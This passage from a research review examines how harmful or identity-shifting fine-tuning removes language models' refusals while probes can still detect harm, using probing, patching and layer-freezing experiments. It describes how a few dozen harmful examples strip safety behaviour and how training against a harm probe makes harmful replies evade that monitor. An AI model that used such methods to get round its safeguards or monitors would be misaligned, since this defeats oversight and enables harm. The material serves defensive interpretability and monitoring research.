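A check on Llama-3.1-8B used separate prompts for fitting and testing and excluded any prompt that could have appeared in the fine-tuning data. The frozen AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942. Harmful requests still generally ranked above harmless ones on new prompts, but less consistently than in the main results.

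### How much of the signal comes from pretraining

A surviving signal might be left over from safety training, or the model might have had it before that training. To find out which, Lee and colleagues examined three base models, the pretrained models that developers turned into the aligned versions. They gave each base model the same tokens as its aligned version, including the chat template, and fitted a new probe inside each model.

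| Classifier and model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies only, no model | 0.834–0.846 |
| New probe in three never-aligned base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| New probe in their aligned versions | 0.946–0.976 |
| Frozen probe in six fine-tuned models | 0.750–0.995 |

The base models separated the prompts almost as well as the aligned ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving separability comes from the pretrained representation. If so, recognition survives fine-tuning that erodes safety because it never depended much on safety training. Zhao and colleagues make a related suggestion, citing the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly shapes the form of its answers.

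In every comparison, alignment roughly halved the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 9, for example, that share fell from 8.5% to 4.2% as AUROC rose from 0.915 in the base model to 0.958 in the aligned one. The AUROC gains from base to aligned models, 0.026 to 0.043, look small partly because AUROC has little room to rise near 1. Alignment may have sharpened the harm signal, or it may have made the distinction easier to read at the last template token by adding a refusal signal that accompanies the harm signal.

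The control also does not show what fine-tuning did to this extra part. The researchers fitted new probes in the base and aligned models but applied frozen probes to the fine-tuned models, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The lowest frozen-probe score, 0.750, is below every base-model score and the word-frequency baseline. The signal may have decayed in that model, or it may have moved to a direction that the old probe detects poorly.

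Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

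The probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. Lee and colleagues showed that a base model contains a harm signal, and Tsatsos showed that the same linear classifier can still read it after instruction tuning and after a much larger fine-tuning run. But he did not measure refusal, so his result is evidence of how durable the representation is, and doesn't show whether it survives the loss of safety behaviour. He also ran chat models on plain text without their usual template.

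### Why a preserved ranking can fail as a detector

A detector with a high AUROC still needs a suitable cut-off to work. Lee and colleagues found that the original cut-offs often stopped working after fine-tuning.

A linear probe gives an activation *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant, and it flags the request if the score is above zero. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector *d* to the activation of every request. The new score is

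*s*(*x* + *d*) = *s*(*x*) + *w* · *d*

Every score changes by the same amount, *w* · *d*, so the order stays the same, but the scores may end up on the wrong side of zero.

For example, take a model whose activations have only two numbers, with *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −6. Fine-tuning adds *d* = (−2, 0) to every activation, so every score falls by 4.

| Request | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
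|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (3, 2) | 2 | (1, 2) | −2 |
| Harmful, second | (4, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Harmless, first | (1, 2) | −2 | (−1, 2) | −6 |
| Harmless, second | (1, 1) | −3 | (−1, 1) | −7 |

Both harmful requests still score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. But the probe now classes all four requests as harmless, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A shift at right angles to the probe's weights, such as *d* = (1, −2), would not change the scores, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

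Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of the frozen probe with its original cut-off 72 times. It ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the measurements. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, since the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy tended to be lower where the probe's average score had moved further, relative to the spread of the original scores (rank correlation −0.80).

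A second test had two harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a probe that called every prompt harmless would score one third. Some of the probes on Tulu-3-8B (one of the two Llama-based models) and OLMo-2-7B scored 0.33 or 0.34, so the shift had led them to class nearly everything as harmless. Moving the cut-off restored part of the lost accuracy, which is further evidence that much of the failure came from where the scores fell relative to the cut-off.

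Training can also cause this shift more directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against a frozen harm probe, so lowering the probe's score was a goal of the training. The average scores of harmful and harmless replies both fell, and the average for harmful replies crossed the fixed boundary, so the probe stopped flagging them. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern on prompts, although their training didn't use a probe.

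### Shifts at one token and stability at another

The results so far seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness scores of harmful requests hardly changed, while Lee and colleagues found that probe scores shifted enough to make the original cut-offs useless. Token position may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues read the last input token, which is the last template token when the chat template is present, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this token group mainly by whether the model refuses.

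A probe fitted there on an aligned model would pick up refusal as well as harmfulness, because the two usually occur together. If fine-tuning then made the model accept every request, the probe's scores for harmful requests would fall, even if the activations at the last instruction token still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as before. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

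This explanation predicts a visible change at the last template token, but Zhao and colleagues reported that the refusal representation also changed little, which makes the explanation less certain. Their measure may be less sensitive because it averages over all layers, which could dilute a large shift in a few of them. Lee and colleagues scored individual layers, used different models, and took their harmful answers from another source.

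A refusal signal can't easily explain everything the probe detects, either. The ranking mostly persisted after the models stopped refusing, but it should have largely disappeared if the probe had detected only a completed decision to refuse. Base models, which were never aligned, also show a similar ranking at the same token. A weakened refusal signal could still contribute to the ranking if it remained slightly stronger for harmful requests.

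Tsatsos found that scores can also shift relative to a probe's cut-off near the end of the instruction. He averaged activations over the last eight tokens of prompts with no template after them. With the default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The scores of these prompts moved towards the harmful side, the opposite direction from Lee and colleagues' scores. So a shift in the scores does not require a loss of refusal. A direct test would apply frozen probes at both token positions in the same fine-tuned models and report the scores of harmful and harmless requests separately.

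### Directions that rotate

Fine-tuning may also rotate the harmfulness direction. The clearest evidence comes from models that write code. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4° relative to the aligned models. Across five models, the probability that a reply opened with a refusal fell during the same training from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

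An angle of 54° sounds like serious damage to recognition, but an angle alone does not show how much information is lost. Tsatsos derived what a rotation would do to a frozen probe in a simple case. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and that the only change is a rotation by an angle θ. The frozen probe then keeps a share cos θ of the available separation between the two groups. In terms of AUROC, this gives

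AUROC of the frozen probe = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUROC of a new probe))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If a new probe in the fine-tuned model would score 0.97, the formula gives the following.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 54.4° | 0.58 | 0.86 |
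| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, a rotation of 54.4° would make an existing probe noticeably worse but leave it well above chance. A newly trained probe would lose no accuracy, since the formula assumes the information is still present in a different direction. A large angle therefore does not show that the model has stopped representing harm.

In Tsatsos's measurements, the directions turned by 17° to 35°, with no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

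To check whether harm was unusual in this respect, he also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of these rotated by about as much as the safety direction. Directions in these models generally rotate by about this much when the models are trained on that much new text. The study of code models reports a larger angle, 54.4°, but has no similar comparison, so it is unclear how much of that rotation is specific to harm. Fine-tuning on some explicitly harmful data also weakens the signal in a model's upper layers.

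### Harm or words associated with harm

A probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones by detecting alarming words. Such a probe would keep working after fine-tuning whether or not the model represented the request as harmful, because a model that agrees to write a phishing email still has to represent the word "phishing" to write the email.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that many harm probes rely on the wording of requests rather than their harmfulness. They trained probes on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, mainly using last-layer activations at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. But a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

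The probes performed badly on unfamiliar datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 99.4% on the kind of data it was trained on but recognised only 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. Both datasets contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests that score above a fixed cut-off. A shift in the scores like the one in fine-tuned models could lower that share just as much, even if the probe still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones. The figures therefore don't measure how much of its ability to rank requests the probe lost.

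In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a language model to replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping their form, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe correctly classed only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless requests, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned to associate a style of instruction with harm. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest as harmful, which suggests that they relied on individual words too.

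In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a model trained against a probe answered one harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe. A newly fitted probe still detected harmfulness in the reply, with its highest scores on the token "bomb".

What a probe learns depends on the examples used to fit it. Wang and colleagues usually contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions and questions, which differ in vocabulary and phrasing. Tsatsos fitted his probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, and tested them only on types of prompt not used in fitting. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text, so the activations contained information about harm beyond the vocabulary.

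The base-model probes had a smaller advantage over the text classifier on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 0.03. The probes also raised many false alarms on these prompts, which suggests that they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

Lee and colleagues' results fall between these cases. Their frozen probes beat the word-frequency baseline in 67 of 72 measurements. On the separate Llama prompts, however, the weakest frozen probe scored 0.824 and the baseline 0.813, so at least one probe was barely better than counting words. Zhao and colleagues' score did better than a word detector in the original models, where it placed refused questions that contained alarming words among the harmless requests. They did not report this test for the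 fine-tuned models, where it would help show whether the distinction survives.

### Decodable, judged and used

"The model still recognises harm" could mean three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest is that a classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a request is harmful. The second is that the model labels the request harmful when asked. The strongest is that this recognition of harm influences how the model replies to the request.

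The fine-tuning experiments give good evidence that harm stays decodable, at least for the direct requests and moderate amounts of harmful data that the researchers tried. They give less evidence about whether the model still judges harmful requests to be harmful. The reply inversion task, in which the model answers whether a request could cause harm, would test this, but Zhao and colleagues report it for the original chat models. The task uses "Certainly" as the answer for a harmful request, and training on compliant answers might make a model say "Certainly" more often whatever the request. The test would therefore be convincing only if the fine-tuned model also kept answering "No" for harmless requests.

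Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that linear probes could predict answers that aligned models refuse to give but gave when jailbroken. Probes fitted on base models sometimes worked on the instruction-tuned versions. The decoded information also correlated with the models' behaviour on tasks that asked for comparisons. The researchers describe this as a hint that models may be "using" the representations (their quotation marks), but the correlation doesn't show whether the representation affects the behaviour or whether both reflect something else in the model.

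A harm signal can be decoded from a model that doesn't use it, as the never-aligned base models show. The fine-tuned models refuse less often, so the signal no longer reliably leads to refusal, though it could still affect their replies in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that harm recognition survives fine-tuning. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the lower layers of the six models fixed while they fine-tuned the upper ones on 100 harmful examples. The models still gave almost no recognisable refusals. But 30% of 1,800 replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase and were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7% after unrestricted fine-tuning. Two thirds of these safe replies included an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, a model asked to create a program that steals a company's data repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal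 and unethical". The request's harmfulness had affected the reply, although the model no longer declined in the usual words. Freezing the lower layers may have preserved this effect, so the result does not apply directly to models whose layers all changed.

Clean-state patching, a more direct test of what the fine-tuned models lack, restored refusal. A fine-tuned model's own activations must therefore lack something that refusal needs, even when a probe can still detect from them that the request is harmful.

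## Where the path from recognition to refusal breaks

Probes can still detect harm in the activations of fine-tuned models that no longer refuse, so at least part of the damage probably lies between recognising a harmful request and declining it. To locate the damage, researchers first need to know how an undamaged model gets from recognition to refusal.

### The path in an undamaged model

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, traced part of this path in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wrote 55 harmful instructions and gave each one a harmless counterpart that differed in as few words as possible, for example by asking how to make a pie instead of a bomb. They ran the model on the harmless version but replaced one activation, at one token and one layer, with the corresponding activation from the harmful version. Then they measured how far the prediction for the first word of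 the reply moved from "Sure" towards "Sorry". The two prompts differ only in the harmful words, so an activation that shifts the prediction towards "Sorry" must carry information from those words.

The researchers repeated this at every token and layer to see where the information was at each depth. It reached the first template token after the request around layer 10 of 32, and the last tokens of the input around layer 14. Later layers turned it into a refusal signal. From about layer 14, a probe at the final token also separated harmful from harmless requests well.

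These results suggest that the template tokens carry information about harm to the position where the reply begins. However, the map covers only one model and one pair of opening words, and a successful copy does not show whether the activation at that point represents harm or an early form of refusal.

Later work separates the roles of attention and MLPs within each layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pretrained models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. In the pretrained models, the attention updates already carried information about harm, especially in early layers. In the instruction-tuned versions, the MLP updates wrote most of the refusal signal into the residual stream. Altering attention updates early in the network shifted that signal, but restoring the original MLP updates further along undid much of the shift. Attention therefore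 seems to affect refusal largely through the MLPs that process its output.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) found that an attention head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B starts converting detected content into refusal, and heads in later layers amplify the signal. The layer-17 head has little direct effect on the output and cannot produce a refusal without the later layers.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that developers create most of this refusal mechanism in post-training. The direction that triggers refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its precursor. Refusal would then be added to a model that could already detect harm, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that never-aligned base models separate harmful from harmless prompts.

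*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same order of events in a multilingual model. Information about harm was most readable at layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanies refusal was small in early layers and very large by layer 18. That change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. It may have grown partly because activations generally get larger with depth.

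### Recognised harm without refusal

A model's recognition of harm does not always determine its reply, even without fine-tuning that erodes safety. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined censorship in language models of Chinese origin. Probes detected politically sensitive content equally accurately across models, yet the models answered the same prompts with propaganda, facts or evasion.

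Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found a similar gap for harmful requests when they studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave harmful replies to 41.67% of the harmful requests sampled from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarially worded prompts. The ordinary model did so for 8.33%.

Most of the difference arose while the model processed the prompt. The rate of harmful replies fell to 9.6% when FlexiDepth ran all its layers only while processing the prompt, compared with 36.4% when it did so only while generating the reply. Running every layer on the prompt also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 12.0% to 27.6%, so some of the recovered refusals were indiscriminate.

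The effect also depended on which layer was restored. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone during prompt reading lowered the rate of harmful replies from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 alone lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 alone did not change it.

To see whether the skipped layers were needed for recognition, Li and Harris trained a probe on the final input token at each layer. The layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. Even so, for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the danger score at layer 20 was positive and the model still gave a harmful answer. The model in this test appears to have been FlexiDepth, which can skip only layers 17 to 32. If so, the signal at layer 16 formed before any skipping.

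In a few cases, refusal depended on a single later layer. The model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer, though the probe had already scored the request as clearly harmful at layer 16. Across all the researchers' tests, skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged.

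Skipping a layer damages a model differently from fine-tuning, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the experiment shows that a model can have a readable harm signal and still comply with a harmful request because a later part of its computation is missing.

### Giving a fine-tuned model the original's activations

To find out where fine-tuning breaks the path, Lee and colleagues used clean-state patching on their six models, each fine-tuned on up to a hundred harmful examples. They replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the original model's, and the remaining layers, with their fine-tuned weights, produced the next token. Both models then received that token as input, because if the original model wrote its own reply, its activations would soon come from different text.

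The researchers compared each result with a floor, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate without any patch, and a ceiling, its refusal rate when the patch covers the last layer. In one set of Llama-3.1-8B runs, the ceiling was between 0.92 and 0.96. Patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 0.05, while patching layer 15 gave at least 0.77. The transition depth in these runs was layer 15, because patching there raised the refusal rate above half the ceiling and patching layer 12 did not.

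Refusal returned over a few layers in the other models too, but at different depths. After training on 100 harmful examples, the transition occurred on average 47% to 53% of the way through the network in four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It occurred at 65% in Qwen2.5-14B and 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. These figures are approximate because the researchers patched only eight layers in each model, three to five layers apart.

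Inserting another model's activations could disrupt a harmful reply without restoring anything specific to the request. Lee and colleagues tested this with several controls. When they replaced the model's activations with its own, nothing changed, so the procedure does not cause refusals by itself. They then inserted the original model's activations from a different prompt, either another harmful request or a harmless one. The table gives the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B over three training runs.

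| Patched layer | Activations from the same harmful request | Activations from another harmful request | Activations from a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 14 | 0.15–0.75 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 18 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.00–0.07 |
| 23 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 27 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.00 |

Activations from a harmless request hardly ever produced a refusal, so disruption alone cannot explain the recovery. Activations from another harmful request restored about half of the refusals in the middle layers and nearly all of them at layer 27. The middle layers therefore seem to hold a refusal signal that depends partly on the specific request, and by layer 27 the signal works for almost any harmful request.

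### What the transition depth reveals

Fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network, but the fine-tuned layers above the transition depth still produced refusals when given the original activations. In these models, then, the changes to the later layers alone are not enough to remove refusal.

Patching layer 12 of Llama failed to restore refusal and patching layer 15 succeeded, so the fine-tuned versions of layers 13 to 15 can prevent refusal even when they start from undamaged activations. The test does not show whether the changes in layers 0 to 12 could also prevent it, because the patch removes their effect. It therefore does not establish that the damage lies only at the transition depth, and Lee and colleagues describe single-layer patching as bounding the damage only from above.

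Fine-tuning must affect the transition depth, because the depth varied with the amount of harmful training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about layer 12 after five examples and layer 17, on average, after 100, although the original model was the same. The original model might also affect the depth, if the transition marks the layer at which that model finishes forming its refusal. A patch before that layer would transfer only recognition, and the damaged layers would still have to turn it into refusal.

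The researchers also looked for the last layer at which each original model wrote along its refusal direction. This layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in two others, so the transition does not simply mark where the original model stops writing along that direction.

### Freezing the layers up to the transition

Fine-tuning can remove refusal without changing the layers up to the transition depth. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating the fine-tuning with those layers frozen, so that only the layers above could change. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze layers 0 to 17, and after training on 100 harmful examples the model's refusal rate was still between 0.00 and 0.01.

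| Model | Layers in total | Frozen layers | Refusal rate after training with frozen layers | Transition depth without freezing | Transition depth with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 0.00–0.01 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 0–15 | 0.00–0.03 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 0.00–0.02 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 0.00–0.01 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 0.00 | 31 | 35–40 |
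| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 0.00–0.01 | 36–40 | 43 |

The frozen layers are identical to those of the original model, so they compute the same activations for any prompt. A probe at or below layer 17 of the frozen Llama would therefore give the same scores before and after fine-tuning. Refusal disappeared anyway, so in this model the cause must be how the later layers use those activations. This is stronger evidence for a break after recognition than a high probe score, because the design of the experiment guarantees that the activations are intact.

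The transition depth rose in every model except OLMo-2-7B, where it was already layer 18 in one unrestricted run. Part of this rise is unavoidable because patching a frozen layer replaces activations with identical ones. This cannot restore refusal, so the transition must lie above the frozen layers. In Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, it was only two layers above them, which is weak evidence that the damage moved. In Llama, it was about ten layers above, much further than the design requires. Patching the original activations into Llama at layer 18, 21 or 24 did not restore refusal, because the changed layers near the top could override even an almost complete original computation.

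The researchers confirmed this in the opposite direction by copying activations from the partly frozen Llama into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this lowered the original's refusal rate from 0.93–0.95 to zero. Activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data lowered it only to 0.70–0.85. The activations at those layers therefore carried an effect of the harmful training beyond the smaller effect of harmless fine-tuning.

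Lee and colleagues varied how many of Llama's layers they froze during fine-tuning. With only layers 0 to 5 frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, because the layers that usually changed could still change. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, it moved to about layer 29 or 30. The transition's location therefore depends on which layers training can alter, and fine-tuning can break refusal in more than one place.

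The results were similar with different choices of layers. When training could change only the lowest four layers, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models. When it could change only the highest four, refusal nearly disappeared in four models and fell to 10–16% in OLMo-2-7B, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57% to 69% of harmful requests. Llama Guard classified at most 2% of Qwen's replies as unsafe when only the highest four layers were trainable, compared with 60% to 74% when only the lowest four were. Changing only the highest few layers can therefore stop a model from using the words of refusal without making it give harmful help.

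Freezing did work for small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, while the unrestricted version refused at most 5%. In another test, with 100 training examples, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing could protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but not against someone who chooses the proportion of harmful examples. With SPPFT, an earlier method that freezes a band of middle layers, the four models the researchers tested had refusal rates of at most 19% after training on 100 harmful examples.

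### Compliance that outweighs refusal

How the later layers override an intact signal is less clear. One possibility is that fine-tuning strengthens the tendency to comply until it outweighs a refusal signal that is still present. Researchers examine this with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into scores, called logits, for each possible next word.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied the method to a model fine-tuned on harmless data. The logits for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the model answered instead of refusing.

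Suppose, as a made-up example, that an aligned model's last layer scores refusal at 12 and compliance at 8 for a harmful request. The difference is +4, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal score to 11 and raises the compliance score to 15, the difference becomes −4 and the model complies, although it has kept most of its refusal signal.

Leong and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism after harmful fine-tuning. With both kinds of harmful training data they tried, the attention layers above layer 23 and the last layer's MLP raised the scores of compliant openings such as "Here". This increase outweighed the weakened refusal signal from the lower and middle layers. The last MLP contributed most to the change, mainly by promoting compliant words and barely by suppressing words of refusal. However, the method measures only what each layer adds directly to the output,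 and a layer can also influence refusal through the layers after it.

The first of these two studies also used patching. When the researchers copied the final layer's activation at the first position of the reply from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. They call the final layer the dominant causal location, but the result is weak evidence for this because that activation contains nearly everything that determines the first word of the reply. Copying it should restore refusal wherever the damage occurred. For this reason, Lee and colleagues use the last-layer patch as their ceiling.

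### Whether the refusal direction still works

If compliance outweighs refusal, strengthening the refusal signal might restore refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction still exists in their fine-tuned models. To compute a new direction, they took the average activation at the last template token on harmful requests that the model accepted after fine-tuning, and subtracted the average on harmless requests. When they added this direction to the activations of other harmless requests, the models refused at high rates, about as often as with the direction from before fine-tuning. The effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

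It is unclear why adding this direction causes refusal. The direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the fine-tuned model accepts, so adding it to a harmless request at the last template token moves the activation towards that of an accepted harmful request. That alone should not cause refusal. A likely explanation is the strength of the intervention. In their main steering experiments, the researchers added a direction to every token of the request, a much stronger push than the natural difference at one token. If they did the same here, the experiment shows that the later layers can still turn a strong refusal signal into a refusal, but not that the signal from a real harmful request is strong enough.

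Lee and colleagues tested whether adding the original model's refusal direction to the residual stream of fine-tuned models would restore refusal of harmful requests. They tried various layer ranges and several strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting raised it to 98%, close to the original 99%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, which the original never refused.

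Refusal in the original models depended on this direction, as it did in the models Arditi and colleagues studied, but the direction alone is not enough to restore refusal in a fine-tuned model.

The missing information might lie along some other single direction. To test this, the researchers subtracted the fine-tuned model's activations from the original model's for each prompt and found the direction that accounted for most of the difference. They then compared the effects of restoring only the part of the difference along this direction, only the rest, and all of it.

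| Model and layer | Everything | Main direction only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In OLMo-2-13B, one direction contains almost everything required for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, refusal depends on a combination of components, and neither the main direction nor the remainder fully restores it. The test covered only four fine-tuned models, so it is uncertain how common each pattern is.

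The experiments on the refusal direction ask different questions of the damaged model.

| Intervention | What a successful result would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction computed after fine-tuning to harmless requests (Zhao and colleagues) | The later layers still respond to a strong refusal signal | Frequent refusals, slightly weaker after more training |
| Add the original direction while the model processes harmful requests (Lee and colleagues) | The model lacks only this direction and still responds to it | Little recovery in Llama, indiscriminate refusal in Qwen |
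| Restore the main difference from the original activations (Lee and colleagues) | The model lacks some single direction | Recovery in OLMo-2-13B, little in Llama and Yi |
| Restore all the original activations (Lee and colleagues) | The later layers can refuse if they receive everything | Recovery above the transition depth |

The results of Zhao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues may therefore only appear to conflict because they added different things to different requests. The refusal direction could also rotate during training, so that later layers respond better to the new direction than to the one taken from the original model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction during instruction fine-tuning in three models and found that it rotated most in the first stage of training and changed strongly in the deeper layers of every model.

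The original refusal direction can still help when fine-tuning has done less damage. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested it in Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on medical data. Fine-tuning can shift the layer at which the refusal direction is easiest to find, so the researchers built the original direction into the weights of the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction appeared. The success rate of a jailbreak using optimised character strings fell from 31% to 4%. But this model had never started to comply with ordinary harmful requests, so most of its path to refusal was probably still intact.

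## Which training data damage recognition as well as refusal

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on harmful requests with compliant answers. Other data can also remove refusal but may damage different parts of a model. Leong and colleagues tested this in 2024 by dividing refusal into three stages and examining each after two kinds of fine-tuning.

### Three stages of refusal

In the first stage, the model identifies harmful features in the request and converts them into a refusal signal. In the second, it turns that signal into the opening words of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot". In the third, it completes the refusal, perhaps with a reason or a safer suggestion, and adds no unsafe content. The researchers treat the opening as a separate stage because jailbreaks that change a reply's first words are especially effective.

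The first stage includes both harm recognition and the start of refusal execution, where the model converts recognised harm into a refusal signal. Fine-tuning could therefore damage this stage while leaving the information about harm intact.

### Ten harmful examples and ten identity-shifting examples

Leong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they chose for its extensive safety training. They trained one copy on ten harmful instructions with compliant answers, and another on ten identity-shifting examples written by Qi and colleagues. The identity-shifting examples contain no openly harmful requests, but they teach the model to introduce itself under a new identity at the start of each reply and then do what the user asks.

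Both kinds of data removed nearly all of the model's safety behaviour. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the average rose from close to 1 to about 4.5 in both cases. About three quarters of the replies received the highest rating. The researchers compared versions of the two models with closely matched scores, so an internal difference between them would not just reflect a difference in how harmful they were.

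To test the first stage, they computed the difference between the original model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at the final input token in each layer. They used the resulting directions, one per layer, as frozen probes. The probes worked almost as well on the identity-shifted model as on the original. On the model trained on harmful examples, the probes worked in the middle layers, but their performance dropped sharply above layer 19 of 32.

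Leong and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the activations. Training on harmful examples moved the activations of harmful requests much further than those of harmless ones, while identity-shifting moved both by a similar distance. They conclude that identity-shifting moves activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. The unchanged probe results are better evidence for this than the similar distances, which could also come from moving every request by the same amount along the harmfulness direction.

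For the second stage, they compared the logits of common opening words before and after training. Both kinds of data raised the logits of compliant openings by about 4 points on average, but harmful examples lowered the logits of refusal openings by 7.0 points and identity-shifting examples lowered them by 3.9. Compared with a word whose logit stayed the same, a drop of 7.0 makes a word about 1,100 times less likely, and a drop of 3.9 about 50 times. Harmful examples lowered the refusal logits partly through the MLPs in layers 18 to 23, close to where the probes began to fail. Identity-shifting examples had little effect on those MLPs.

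For the third stage, the researchers started each reply with the first words of a refusal written by the original model and let the fine-tuned model continue. Llama Guard judged whether the continuation was unsafe. They divided the number of unsafe replies by the number the same model gave without the added opening, so a ratio of 0.5 means the opening halved the number of unsafe replies. The ratio stayed near 0.5 even when the opening was 50 tokens long. It was generally higher for the identity-shifted model, which was therefore worse at finishing a refusal. A system prompt that encourages safe behaviour helped both models only a little.

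| Measurement | After ten harmful examples | After ten identity-shifting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (1 to 5) | About 4.5 | About 4.5 |
| Frozen harm probe | Sharp drop above layer 19 | Close to the original model |
| Average change in refusal openings | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average change in compliant openings | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Unsafe text after a refusal opening | Frequent | More frequent |

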